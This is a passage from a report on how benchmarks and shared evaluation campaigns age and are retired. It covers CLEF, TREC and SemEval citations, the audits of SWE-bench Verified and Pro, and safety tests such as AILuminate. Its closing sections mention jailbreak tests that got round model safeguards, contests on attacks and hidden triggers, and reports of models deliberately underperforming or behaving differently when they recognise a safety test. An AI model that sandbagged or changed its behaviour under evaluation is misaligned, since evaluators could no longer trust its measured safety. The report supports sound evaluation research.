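| CLEF eHealth, 2012–2017 | 184 papers | 1,299 | 7.1 |
| SemEval, 2012–2019 | Overview papers for 96 tasks | 7,834 | About 82 |

SemEval's average is so high largely because it leaves out participants' papers, which usually get fewer citations. At CLEF, overview papers averaged roughly 28 citations and participants' papers about 8. The comparison between CLEF and TRECVID also depends on which papers are counted. When Tsikrika and colleagues counted only TRECVID's workshop papers, its average rose to 11.2, above CLEF's 9.3 for the same years.

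In the health study, Suominen and colleagues also report a much larger figure, a "scholarly citation influence" of almost 963,000. This is the 1,299 citations multiplied by the 741 coauthors, so it would rise if the same papers had more coauthors. The median paper had three citations.

*The Scholarly Impact of CLEF 2010–2017* (Larsen, 2019) extended the CLEF analysis and added the working notes, the less formal papers that participants write for the workshop. Overview papers again received many citations. CLEF published too few papers each year to account for all the citations, so Larsen concluded that a significant share came from outside CLEF.

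### A few papers take most of the citations

In CLEF's first decade, the most cited quarter of papers received 72% of the citations, and the least cited quarter received 1.5%. Tsikrika and colleagues summarised how unevenly citations were distributed with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all. It equals the average difference in citations between all pairs of papers, divided by twice the average number of citations per paper.

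Suppose four papers have 0, 1, 3 and 12 citations, an average of 4. The differences between the six pairs add up to 38. The Gini formula counts each pair twice and also pairs each paper with itself, so the differences total 76 over 16 pairings, an average of 4.75. Dividing that by 8, twice the average citation count, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.59, compared with 0.63 for CLEF.

The coefficient was below 0.5 for most of the earliest editions and above 0.65 for the last four. Part of this rise may be because many of the newer papers had not had time to collect any citations.

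Overview papers made up 11% of the CLEF papers and received 30% of the citations overall and 55% for the 2009 edition. Seven of the ten most cited papers were overviews, which Tsikrika and colleagues take as a sign of interest in CLEF's data and evaluation methods. But the most cited paper, with 229 citations, was an essay by Voorhees on the philosophy of evaluating search systems. Its citation count is weak evidence of whether any CLEF task was still useful.

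### Reuse, courtesy and relevance

A researcher might cite an overview paper after testing a new system on the task's data, in a list of earlier work, or because the organisers asked users of the data to cite it. Only the first case involves reusing the test, and even then the scores may no longer be informative.

Citations can understate reuse as well as overstate it. Tsikrika, Seco de Herrera and Müller note that papers using ImageCLEF's data often give only the benchmark's web address, so they don't add to the overview's citation count. This problem is common to research data. *LAND* (2026), a study of 423 datasets for brain-inspired computing, also relies on citations because there are few direct ways to measure use.

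TRECVID provides the clearest example of citation by request, since it suggests a paper for researchers to cite when they refer to the campaign. The paper it recommended in 2006 received more than 400 citations, about a tenth of the total for that year's papers. Thornley and colleagues kept it in their count because they considered it important. Many of those who cited it had probably used the campaign's data, but the citations alone do not show how many did, or which year's data they used.

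Wysocki and colleagues found 6,958 citations of SemEval task papers from outside the workshop's proceedings and 876 from inside. They treat this eightfold difference as proof of SemEval's wider influence. However, a participating team can publish a longer paper at another conference and cite the task there, so a citation from outside the proceedings may come from a participant.

Sentiment tasks received 41% of the citations from outside the proceedings, and tasks on analysing meaning received 35%. The shares of citations from inside the proceedings were almost the same. Sentiment tasks had also attracted 40% of the teams between 2013 and 2017, so their citations may largely reflect how many people took part. Counting only citations from papers that share no authors with the teams or organisers would help to test this.

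Excluding self-citations can greatly reduce citation figures. *How are research data referenced?* (2025) examines a German repository for research data. Other works had referred more than once to 118 of its datasets (7.4%), but only 21 (1.3%) had references from people who had not helped to create them. Campaign data should receive more outside references, since organisers build it for others to use, but the same check would be worth making.

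Citations also favour methods that worked. Thornley and colleagues compared three teams that scored well at TRECVID in 2006 with three that scored badly. The papers that the successful teams published the next year averaged 18 citations each, against 6 for the unsuccessful teams. The comparison covers only six teams, and the successful ones also published far more papers (55 against 8), so their size or reputation may have helped. Thornley and colleagues point out that a failed method can still be useful because it shows others what not to try. A task that ruled out several bad ideas could therefore look unimportant if judged by citations.

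The wording of papers can show a field's current interests better than citations can. TRECVID stopped its task on finding cuts between camera shots after 2007, when progress seemed to have levelled off. In workshop papers from 2003 to 2009, the words "shot" and "boundary" became less common and "concept" became more common. The older papers kept their citations even as researchers moved on to recognising what a video showed.

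### Allowing for age

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the fall in the average for CLEF papers, from 24.4 for the 2001 edition to 5.9 for 2009, may not mean that the campaign was losing influence. The proceedings normally came out the year after each edition, so we can roughly adjust for age by dividing each average by the approximate number of years since publication.

| CLEF edition | Citations per paper by 2013 | Years since publication | Citations per paper per year |
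|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 24.4 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 12.1 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 2005 | 11.0 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 2007 | 8.9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 2009 | 5.9 | 3 | 2.0 |

After this adjustment, the decline disappears. Without Voorhees's essay, the high figure for 2001 drops to 1.7. The adjustment is rough because papers may get most of their citations in the first few years, which would make the newer editions look better than they should. But the falling averages in the second column are not evidence that CLEF was in decline.

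Age also complicates comparisons between editions of a lab. Tsikrika and colleagues found that citations often peaked with a lab's second or third edition and then declined. Some decline was to be expected, since later editions had less time to accumulate citations. Two exceptions are more informative because they go against this effect, and in both, new data seems to have revived interest. A task on labelling photographs attracted a lot of interest in its fourth year, when it had a new image collection and new evaluation methods. A lab on searching speech became more influential in 2005, when it switched from broadcast news to conversation.

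#### CLEF and TREC

The same problem affects comparisons between campaigns. TH Köln's call for a student thesis, *Scholarly Impact of CLEF and TREC compared*, put CLEF's citation rate at three times TREC's. The resulting thesis, Kruff's *Comparison of the scholarly impact of CLEF and TREC* (2024), used two other databases, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and largely confirmed that TREC had lost ground.

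Kruff found that TREC's most successful tracks dated from the early 2000s to 2010 and that few recent ones had become established. Over the previous ten years, CLEF had built one or more successful labs in each of four subject areas. TREC had covered three of those areas over 22 years, but with limited success recently.

TREC's older tracks may have done best partly because their papers have had more time to collect citations. But age cannot explain why CLEF's recent labs did better than TREC tracks from the same years. Those labs may serve fields that cite more papers, and CLEF may also have chosen subjects that more people wanted to work on. Neither explanation means that CLEF's tests are better at telling systems apart.

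Database errors could also affect the result. In *Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF*, Kruff and Schaer (2025) found that OpenAlex had wrongly merged some papers into single entries, including overviews from consecutive years of the same track. Overviews tend to be the most cited papers, so such a merger could credit one edition with the citations of several.

### Counting citations after the last edition

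A better measure of a retired task would be the number of citations per year since its last edition. Participants' papers should have less influence on this figure, because most of them appear during the task or soon after it ends. A researcher could calculate it as follows:

1. Find the papers that cite the task's overviews, as well as those that give only the name or web address of the data.
2. Sort them by the year in which each citing paper appeared.
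3. Set aside papers by the task's organisers and participants.
4. Read a sample of the rest and record whether each one reports a new score, uses the data in another way or only mentions the task.

The fourth step takes the most work, but it is the only one that shows what the citation was for. *The Impact of CHIIR Publications* (2024) describes a similar analysis for a conference on how people search for information. Researchers read a sample of the passages containing the citations.

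The table shows how the results might look for two invented tasks that ended in the same year.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations up to a year after the last edition | 240 | 90 |
| Citations in the next five years | 60 | 210 |
| Later papers by outsiders that report a new score | 10 | 150 |
| Total citations | 300 | 300 |

The citation totals are equal, but interest in Task A mostly ended when the task did, while outsiders kept using Task B's data. Task B's later citations are good evidence of reuse, but they do not show that the test is still informative, because researchers may be choosing it out of habit, as some may have done with TREC's old ad hoc collections.

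The date of the citing paper matters because databases keep adding older papers. Two studies of ImageCLEF, in 2011 and 2013, counted citations to nearly the same set of papers. Between the two, Google Scholar's total rose by 364 citations (23%) and Scopus's by 91 (50%). More than a third of Google Scholar's increase went to papers from the 2004 edition, whereas most of Scopus's went to papers from 2007 to 2009. Tsikrika and colleagues could not tell how many of the new citations came from new papers and how many from older papers that the databases had recently added.

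Most papers are cited less as they age, so yearly citation counts need a comparison group, such as other papers published in the same field and year. A successor task can also distort the counts if users of the old data start citing its overview paper instead.

Tasks that are still running need a different measure. Angelini and colleagues suggest the average number of citations per paper in the first three years after publication, calculated separately for each track. This gives old and new editions the same amount of time to collect citations. But the results arrive too late for many decisions, since a typical TREC track ends before its first papers have been out for three years.

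### Popular datasets and old tests

Heavy use of an old dataset can give researchers a reason to keep using it. To show that a method is an improvement, they need earlier scores on the same data, and a popular dataset has plenty. Reviewers also know it. A new dataset may be better, but people hesitate to use it because it has few scores to compare with, and their hesitation keeps the number of scores low.

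Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They used data from Papers With Code to examine 26,691 machine-learning papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. They counted dataset uses rather than citations, so their figures are closer to actual reuse.

"Reduced, Reused and Recycled: The Life of a Dataset in Machine Learning Research" reports a Gini coefficient for each task, which measures how unevenly papers used the available datasets. By 2020 the median was 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the paper estimates that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, with a smaller increase in language processing. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

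A shortage of new datasets does not explain this. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been made specifically for that task. Yet in the median task, 57.8% of the papers that Koch and colleagues counted for this comparison used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.49% of image generation papers evaluated systems on datasets designed for that task.

Later figures also show heavy concentration, but not whether it has increased. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it covers, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same one, KITTI. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on systems that recommend products or films, where a few datasets dominate and many others are little used.

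Concentration is not always harmful. Koch and colleagues point out that a field needs some agreement on its tests, and that only a few institutions can afford to build large datasets or have access to the necessary data. Popular tests are also not necessarily saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between citations and saturation after allowing for age.

Face recognition suggests that popular datasets may be hard to retire. Eight datasets dominated the field in Koch and colleagues' data. The creators of two of them, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, had recently withdrawn them, MS-Celeb-1M after serious ethical violations. But the totals include papers from before the withdrawals, so they don't show how many researchers kept using the data afterward. A count of papers by year since withdrawal would show this.

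## Capability benchmarks that have no yearly organiser

Most tests of AI capability are static benchmarks, and model developers choose which ones to report when they release a model. In a campaign, the organisers renew the test, score the answers and decide whether the task continues. For most capability benchmarks, different people do these jobs, and sometimes nobody does them.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

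SWE-bench Verified is a programming test that nearly every major AI developer has reported results on at some point. It comes from SWE-bench, which researchers published in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an "issue", a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests, one to check that the patch solves the issue and the other that it has not broken anything else. The patch has to pass every test, and the model cannot see the tests.

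The projects' developers had written these tests to check one particular fix, so some tests rejected other correct fixes. Some issues were also too vague to solve. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500, which it released that August with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the number of reviewers at 93.

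Most of the problems are small. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from an independent testing company, sorts them by the time a programmer would need. It lists 194 at under 15 minutes and only three at more than four hours. Scores rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic |
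| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI |

#### Why OpenAI stopped using it

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months before February 2026, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test, and published its findings on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

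OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six programmers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a patch that did the same job under another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

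OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they could recall. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

The two faults affect scores in opposite directions and are hard to separate in later results. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the test. If they had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered the original fixes, or the reviewers may have been too strict. OpenAI had evidence that one of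 its own models, GPT-5.2, relied on memory. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced a parameter the tests required.

OpenAI published examples of contamination, but not the share of problems each model could recall or the effect on its score. Anthropic tried to estimate the effect in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. It used a Claude model to compare each of Mythos Preview's patches with the original fix and rate the chance that the patch was memorised. Removing the 8 to 15% of problems with the most suspicious patches from each of three SWE-bench tests narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. On the full Verified test, that lead was 13.1 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, although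 Mythos Preview had probably memorised some of the harder problems. The check would miss cases where the model remembered the idea of a fix but wrote it differently, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

The tests could be too lenient as well as too strict. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers, whose projects covered 95 of the 500 issues, would have rejected many of the patches.

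#### Nobody could retire it

OpenAI had created the Verified version, but it could only stop reporting its own scores and ask other developers to do the same. Several kept reporting theirs. Alibaba reported a score for Qwen 3.7 Max in May, according to There's AI For That's page of published results, *SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic reported scores in April and June, and its June table has no score in the space for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

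Outside testers made their own decisions about the benchmark. Epoch AI had rebuilt its testing software and rerun important models 11 days before OpenAI's announcement, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Vals AI kept adding models until 1 September 2026 and has since archived the benchmark because of saturation, a different reason from OpenAI's. The top five models on its list are 1.6 points (eight problems) apart, no more than chance would produce among five equally good models.

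SWE-bench Verified's creators still list it on the SWE-bench website alongside newer tests. In the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of them, Ofir Press, gave a reason to keep it. Press called the test saturated at 93.9% but said that developers below that score still had room to improve. However, contamination makes comparisons between those developers less reliable too.

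OpenAI was also an interested party, since it competes with the companies whose scores it was asking people to disregard. It published enough detail for others to check its examples, but nobody independent was responsible for judging whether its audit justified retiring the benchmark.

### The replacement lasted a few months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI publishes and which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this test too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

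An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five programmers separately reviewed the same problems and found 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation, this time without naming a replacement.

A much earlier warning, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, appeared the day after OpenAI's February announcement. A reader later described in the discussion how they had checked the whole test and found 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable. The reader had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. A campaign's organisers would probably have found such a complaint harder to ignore, because they would have had a workshop and another edition to prepare.

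The testing firm Artificial Analysis also dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm removed it from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the solution from the project's history of changes. After the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, though neither model had changed. Companies that compile indexes can therefore retire a test in practice, and their choice of replacement can determine which agent leads.

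### Who scores the models

Developers usually run the tests themselves, and each chooses how much computing the model may use and the harness, which is the software through which the model reads files and runs commands. Vals AI uses the same simple harness for nearly all models. The table compares Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified results for five models with the figures that the models' four developers published.

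| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% |

The developers' own scores for the five models are almost equal, but Vals AI found a spread of ten points and a different order. This does not prove that the developers exaggerated, because a model may do better in a harness built for it. Qwen 3.7 Max also scored below an older Qwen model at Vals AI, which suggests that something may have gone wrong in that run. For two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's scores matched Vals AI's. But without common rules, a gap of a few points between two developers' scores means little.

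Testers do not all use the same questions. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for an earlier Claude model. Developers also repair tests privately. Anthropic's report on its September 2026 models says experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because the originals were ambiguous, incomplete or contained typos. The corrected test is probably better, but scores on it cannot be compared with scores on the public version.

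Independent scoring is cheap for many tests. At Vals AI's listed cost of $1.29 per problem, running Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified would cost about $650. Access can be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers struggled to evaluate that model because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep the data. Hidden tests of commercial models generally face this problem because the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers.

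### Ways to renew a benchmark

Some benchmarks get new questions or new versions without a yearly workshop. Their organisers have more freedom than a campaign's, but many of the benchmarks depend on one company or a small research group.

#### Adding questions continuously

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add questions over time. LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so a tester can score a model using only problems published after its training data ends. This is similar to WMT's use of new texts each year, but the usable problems depend on the model's training cutoff, so two models may need different tests.

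A group called MathArena maintains ArXivMath, a benchmark that draws new problems every month from the summaries of recent mathematics papers. Automatic and manual checks remove problems that are trivial or cannot be verified. On the 49 problems from June 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7%, according to Anthropic's July report. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance.

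New questions also become stale quickly. Anthropic chose the June set for Opus 5 to avoid overlap with that model's training data. In September it used the same set for Claude Mythos 5.1 and warned that the newer model's training data might include some of the papers. Monthly questions help only if the tester uses a set newer than the model.

Developers can also use questions from contests for people. The United States and international mathematical olympiads each set six new problems a year, at no cost to AI developers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the 2026 US problems, which were published after its training data ended, and reported 97.6%. In July, Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on the international problems. The questions were new, but they could no longer distinguish the best models well, because the organisers set the difficulty for students.

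#### Writing questions that models get wrong

On Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people tried to write questions that a current model would answer wrongly. Other people checked that the questions were fair. Developers could then train a better model, and people would look for its mistakes in the next round.

This method raises the difficulty as models improve. But it puts the model used to choose the questions at a disadvantage, as does CASP's search for proteins that AlphaFold gets wrong. It can also fill a test with oddities that matter little in ordinary use. Facebook, by then called Meta, handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium. Akhtar and colleagues still cite the platform as a design that makes it harder for developers to optimise for a fixed target.

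#### Publishing numbered versions

Other organisers replace the whole test when it becomes too easy. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is now in its third version. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it on donations and offers cash prizes. Contestants' programs run on Kaggle without internet access and with limited computing power, and winners must publish their code. These rules exclude the large commercial models, so the foundation tests them separately. The third version, released in 2026, uses interactive games with no instructions. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on it within months.

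FrontierCode addresses the problem METR found in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent, had project maintainers write the tasks. A patch has to pass hidden tests, and a model checks whether it meets other standards, such as not changing unrelated files. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%.

A new version of a benchmark can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's main set in June and 46.5% on version 1.1 in July. Part of the rise may come from the effort setting, since the July figure is the model's best result across five effort levels. Cognition published version 2.0 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That figure is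 not comparable with scores on either earlier version.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows both the benefit and the drawback of replacing a benchmark. Its developers also built the second test in the table as a successor to the first.

| Test | Anthropic's report | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June 2026 | 89 | 84.3% | 82.7% |
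| FrontierBench 0.1 | July 2026 | 74 | 33.7% | 18.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | September 2026 | 66 | 42.0% | Not stated |

The two models scored almost the same on the first test and 15 points apart on the second. But Fable 5's score fell by about 50 points and then rose again as the tasks and testing conditions changed. Someone who saw only the headline scores could wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

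#### Industry rounds

MLPerf is the closest of these to a campaign, although it measures the speed of computer systems rather than the ability of AI models. MLCommons holds regular rounds in which companies such as Nvidia and Google submit results. In the training rounds, the score is the time a system takes to train a given model to a fixed standard. Submitters run the tests on their own machines under common rules, and their competitors review the results before publication. Competitors have a strong motive to find mistakes, which partly makes up for the lack of an independent tester.

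MLCommons's working groups decide which tests to add and drop. In 2025, for example, they replaced the training test based on GPT-3 with one based on the newer Llama 3.1 405B. Training tests are scored by time, so results can't reach a ceiling like 100%, and a test becomes stale mainly when customers stop training that kind of model. MLCommons's members are well placed to notice this because they sell to those customers, but they also have an interest in choosing tests that suit their products.

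#### Who pays, who scores and who can stop

| Benchmark | Who pays | Who scores | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI for the 2024 review, testers for their own runs | Developers and outside testers | Nobody; each tester stops separately |
| LiveBench | Research groups and a sponsor, the company Abacus.AI | Its maintainers | Its maintainers |
| LiveCodeBench | University research groups | Its maintainers, or anyone with the data | Its maintainers can stop adding problems |
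| Dynabench | Meta, later MLCommons | The platform | The platform's owner |
| ARC-AGI | Donors | The foundation, and Kaggle for the prize | The foundation |
| FrontierCode | Cognition | Cognition, since version 1.1 | Cognition |
| MLPerf | Members and submitters | Submitters, with review by competitors | MLCommons's working groups |

If a test's questions are public, other people can keep running it after its owner closes the leaderboard, as researchers did with TREC's old collections. An owner who keeps the questions private has more control, but users then have to trust the owner to score everyone fairly, even when the owner also sells programming tools, as FrontierCode's does.

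### Linking short-lived tests

If tests last only a few months, their scores cannot show progress over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

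score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the available scores together, so not every model has to be run on every benchmark. Scores from models run on two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other.

In an invented example, model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both.

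| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not run |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | Not run | 60% |

Suppose both slopes are 1. Then a model with score s is ln(s / (1 − s)) units above the test's difficulty. Model B is 2.20 units above the old test's difficulty and 0.85 below the new one's, so the new test is 3.05 units harder. Model C is 0.41 units above the new test's difficulty, which puts it about 3.45 above the old test's. Model A's level equals the old test's difficulty, so C is also about 3.45 units above A. The index can therefore compare A with C even though they were never run on the same test.

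This partly restores the continuity that numbered versions break. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar for TREC by running unchanged systems on old and new collections. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain represents roughly four months of progress. A week later, Epoch AI reported about the same score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

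The index still depends on the quality of its input scores. If model B had memorised part of the old test and its true score was 80%, the distance between A and C would be 2.64 units, not 3.45, even though C was never run on the old test. Errors matter most near 100%. On a test of 500 questions, moving from 97% to 98% takes five more correct answers but changes the estimate about as much as moving from 50% to 60%, which takes fifty. A few faulty questions can therefore seriously distort estimates for the best models on a saturated test.

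A single number also hides differences between skills. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at programming may get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The index also needs a steady supply of new tests that some older models have taken. It can connect those tests, but somebody else usually has to pay for writing them and decide when to stop using them.

### Proposals for formal retirement

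In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues proposed letting an outside body declare benchmarks obsolete. There is no public sign that a regulator, standards body or major developer has adopted the proposal, but organisations that retired benchmarks in 2026 followed parts of it informally. OpenAI published its reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified and named a replacement, as San Joaquin and colleagues recommend, but it acted alone and on its own schedule. Vals AI kept the old scores available with a clear notice that it had stopped testing. Anthropic omitted MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from its April report because it had found many of the images in its training data and could not measure the effect.

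Finding faulty benchmark questions is becoming easier. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses statistics and a language model to pick out suspicious questions for people to check. Across nine well-known benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had real faults, though this figure does not measure how many faulty questions it missed. In response, most benchmark developers agreed that tests should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to maintaining theirs.

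That reluctance is a problem for any formal system, because someone has to repair a test or write its successor after its faults are found. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that creators write rules for revision and retirement when they design a benchmark. Creators could commit, for instance, to reviewing it once the top five models are statistically tied. This would need no new institution, and it would set the conditions before anyone knew which company would benefit. But it would bind only the creators, and funders would have to pay for the review as well as the original test.

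## Whether the campaign model suits AI safety benchmarks

A capability test measures how well a model does something useful, while a safety test measures how readily it does harm or how much it could help someone who wants to. Campaigns have covered parts of AI safety for years, but they mostly compare research teams' tools and methods, such as detectors of AI-written text, and seldom test the leading companies' own models.

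### Recurring safety evaluations

| Evaluation | What it tests | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| PAN (CLEF lab) | Software that detects AI-written text, plagiarism and unsafe reasoning | 82 tasks since 2007, five of them in 2026 |
| CheckThat! (CLEF lab) | Software that helps fact-checkers | Ninth edition in 2026 |
| ELOQUENT (CLEF lab) | Quality and consistency of language models' output | Yearly since 2024 |
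| SemEval hallucination task | Software that finds invented statements in models' output | 2024 and 2025 |
| SemEval unlearning task | Methods for making a model forget sensitive material | 2025 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Methods for finding hidden behaviour planted in a model | 2022 and 2023 |
| SaTML competitions | Attacks on AI systems and defences against them | New contests chosen for each conference |
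| AILuminate | Chat systems' responses to hazardous requests | Version 1.0 in December 2024, with later additions |
| NIST's TrojAI, GenAI and ARIA programmes | Planted behaviour, AI-written content, and risks in use | TrojAI from 2020, the others from 2024 |

The CLEF labs have the most regular schedule. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four 2025 tasks at PAN, one of these labs, drew 112 software submissions and 70 papers. For 2026 the organisers dropped a successful task on rewriting toxic messages to allow time to study its results. They kept a plagiarism task that had drawn few submissions, but rebuilt its data because simple software could spot the copied paragraphs.

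One of PAN's new tasks is about the safety of language models. Teams receive a user's request, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its final answer, and their software must classify the reasoning and the answer as safe or unsafe. Even here, the contest ranks the teams' detectors, not the models that wrote the reasoning.

ELOQUENT comes closer to testing the models. *ELOQUENT CLEF Shared Tasks for Evaluation of Generative Language Model Quality* (2026) describes one task on how well a model adapts to the culture a language expresses, and another on whether readers can tell AI text from human writing.

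The other contests have been shorter-lived or more irregular. In the 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS, the best teams recovered only about 16% of the hidden triggers, roughly what a simple baseline achieved. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held a contest in 2024 in which some teams built defences for a language model and others attacked them. The attackers got past every defence at least once.

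AILuminate is the safety benchmark for commercial models that most resembles a shared evaluation campaign. MLCommons, which also runs MLPerf, sends a chat system thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. An automatic evaluator counts the responses that break the benchmark's guidelines. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested. But AILuminate has no yearly deadline or closing workshop, and MLCommons adds languages and new kinds of test when they are ready. MLCommons (2025) announced the French version, released that February, as the first of several updates that year.

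### How safety tests go stale

A model can do nearly perfectly on a refusal test and still fail in ways the test does not cover. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* compares the grades of 39 unnamed systems on ordinary hazardous prompts with their grades under jailbreaking, when testers also tried to get round the safeguards. Under jailbreaking, 29 systems fell by one grade, six fell by two, and only four kept their grade. A test in English would also miss failures in other languages, and Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites emerging evidence that models can be less safe outside English.

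AILuminate's grades are also relative. A system earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system built from two small open models. On the scale printed with the jailbreak results, that range is 7.7% to 23.1% of responses. A relative grade helps buyers choose between products, but a "Good" system on this scale may still give a harmful answer to one prompt in five. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold of under 0.1%, and none of the 39 systems reached it.

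Very low failure rates are hard to measure. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen prompts without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a day would produce about 3,000 harmful answers daily. The difference between 99.7% and 100% rarely matters on a capability test, but it may be what users most need to know from a safety test.

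Contamination is harder to define for safety tests, because developers are supposed to fix the failures they know about. A developer who trains a model to refuse every prompt on a published list has made it safer on those prompts, and perhaps on similar ones. But the list no longer shows how the model handles requests nobody has thought of. To limit this problem, MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test. A system that does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones has probably been tuned to them.

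Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report found evidence of some models deliberately underperforming in safety tests. New prompts do little to prevent this if they still look like test prompts. AILuminate's prompts are deliberately clear-cut, which makes the responses easier to judge and may also make the test easier to recognise.

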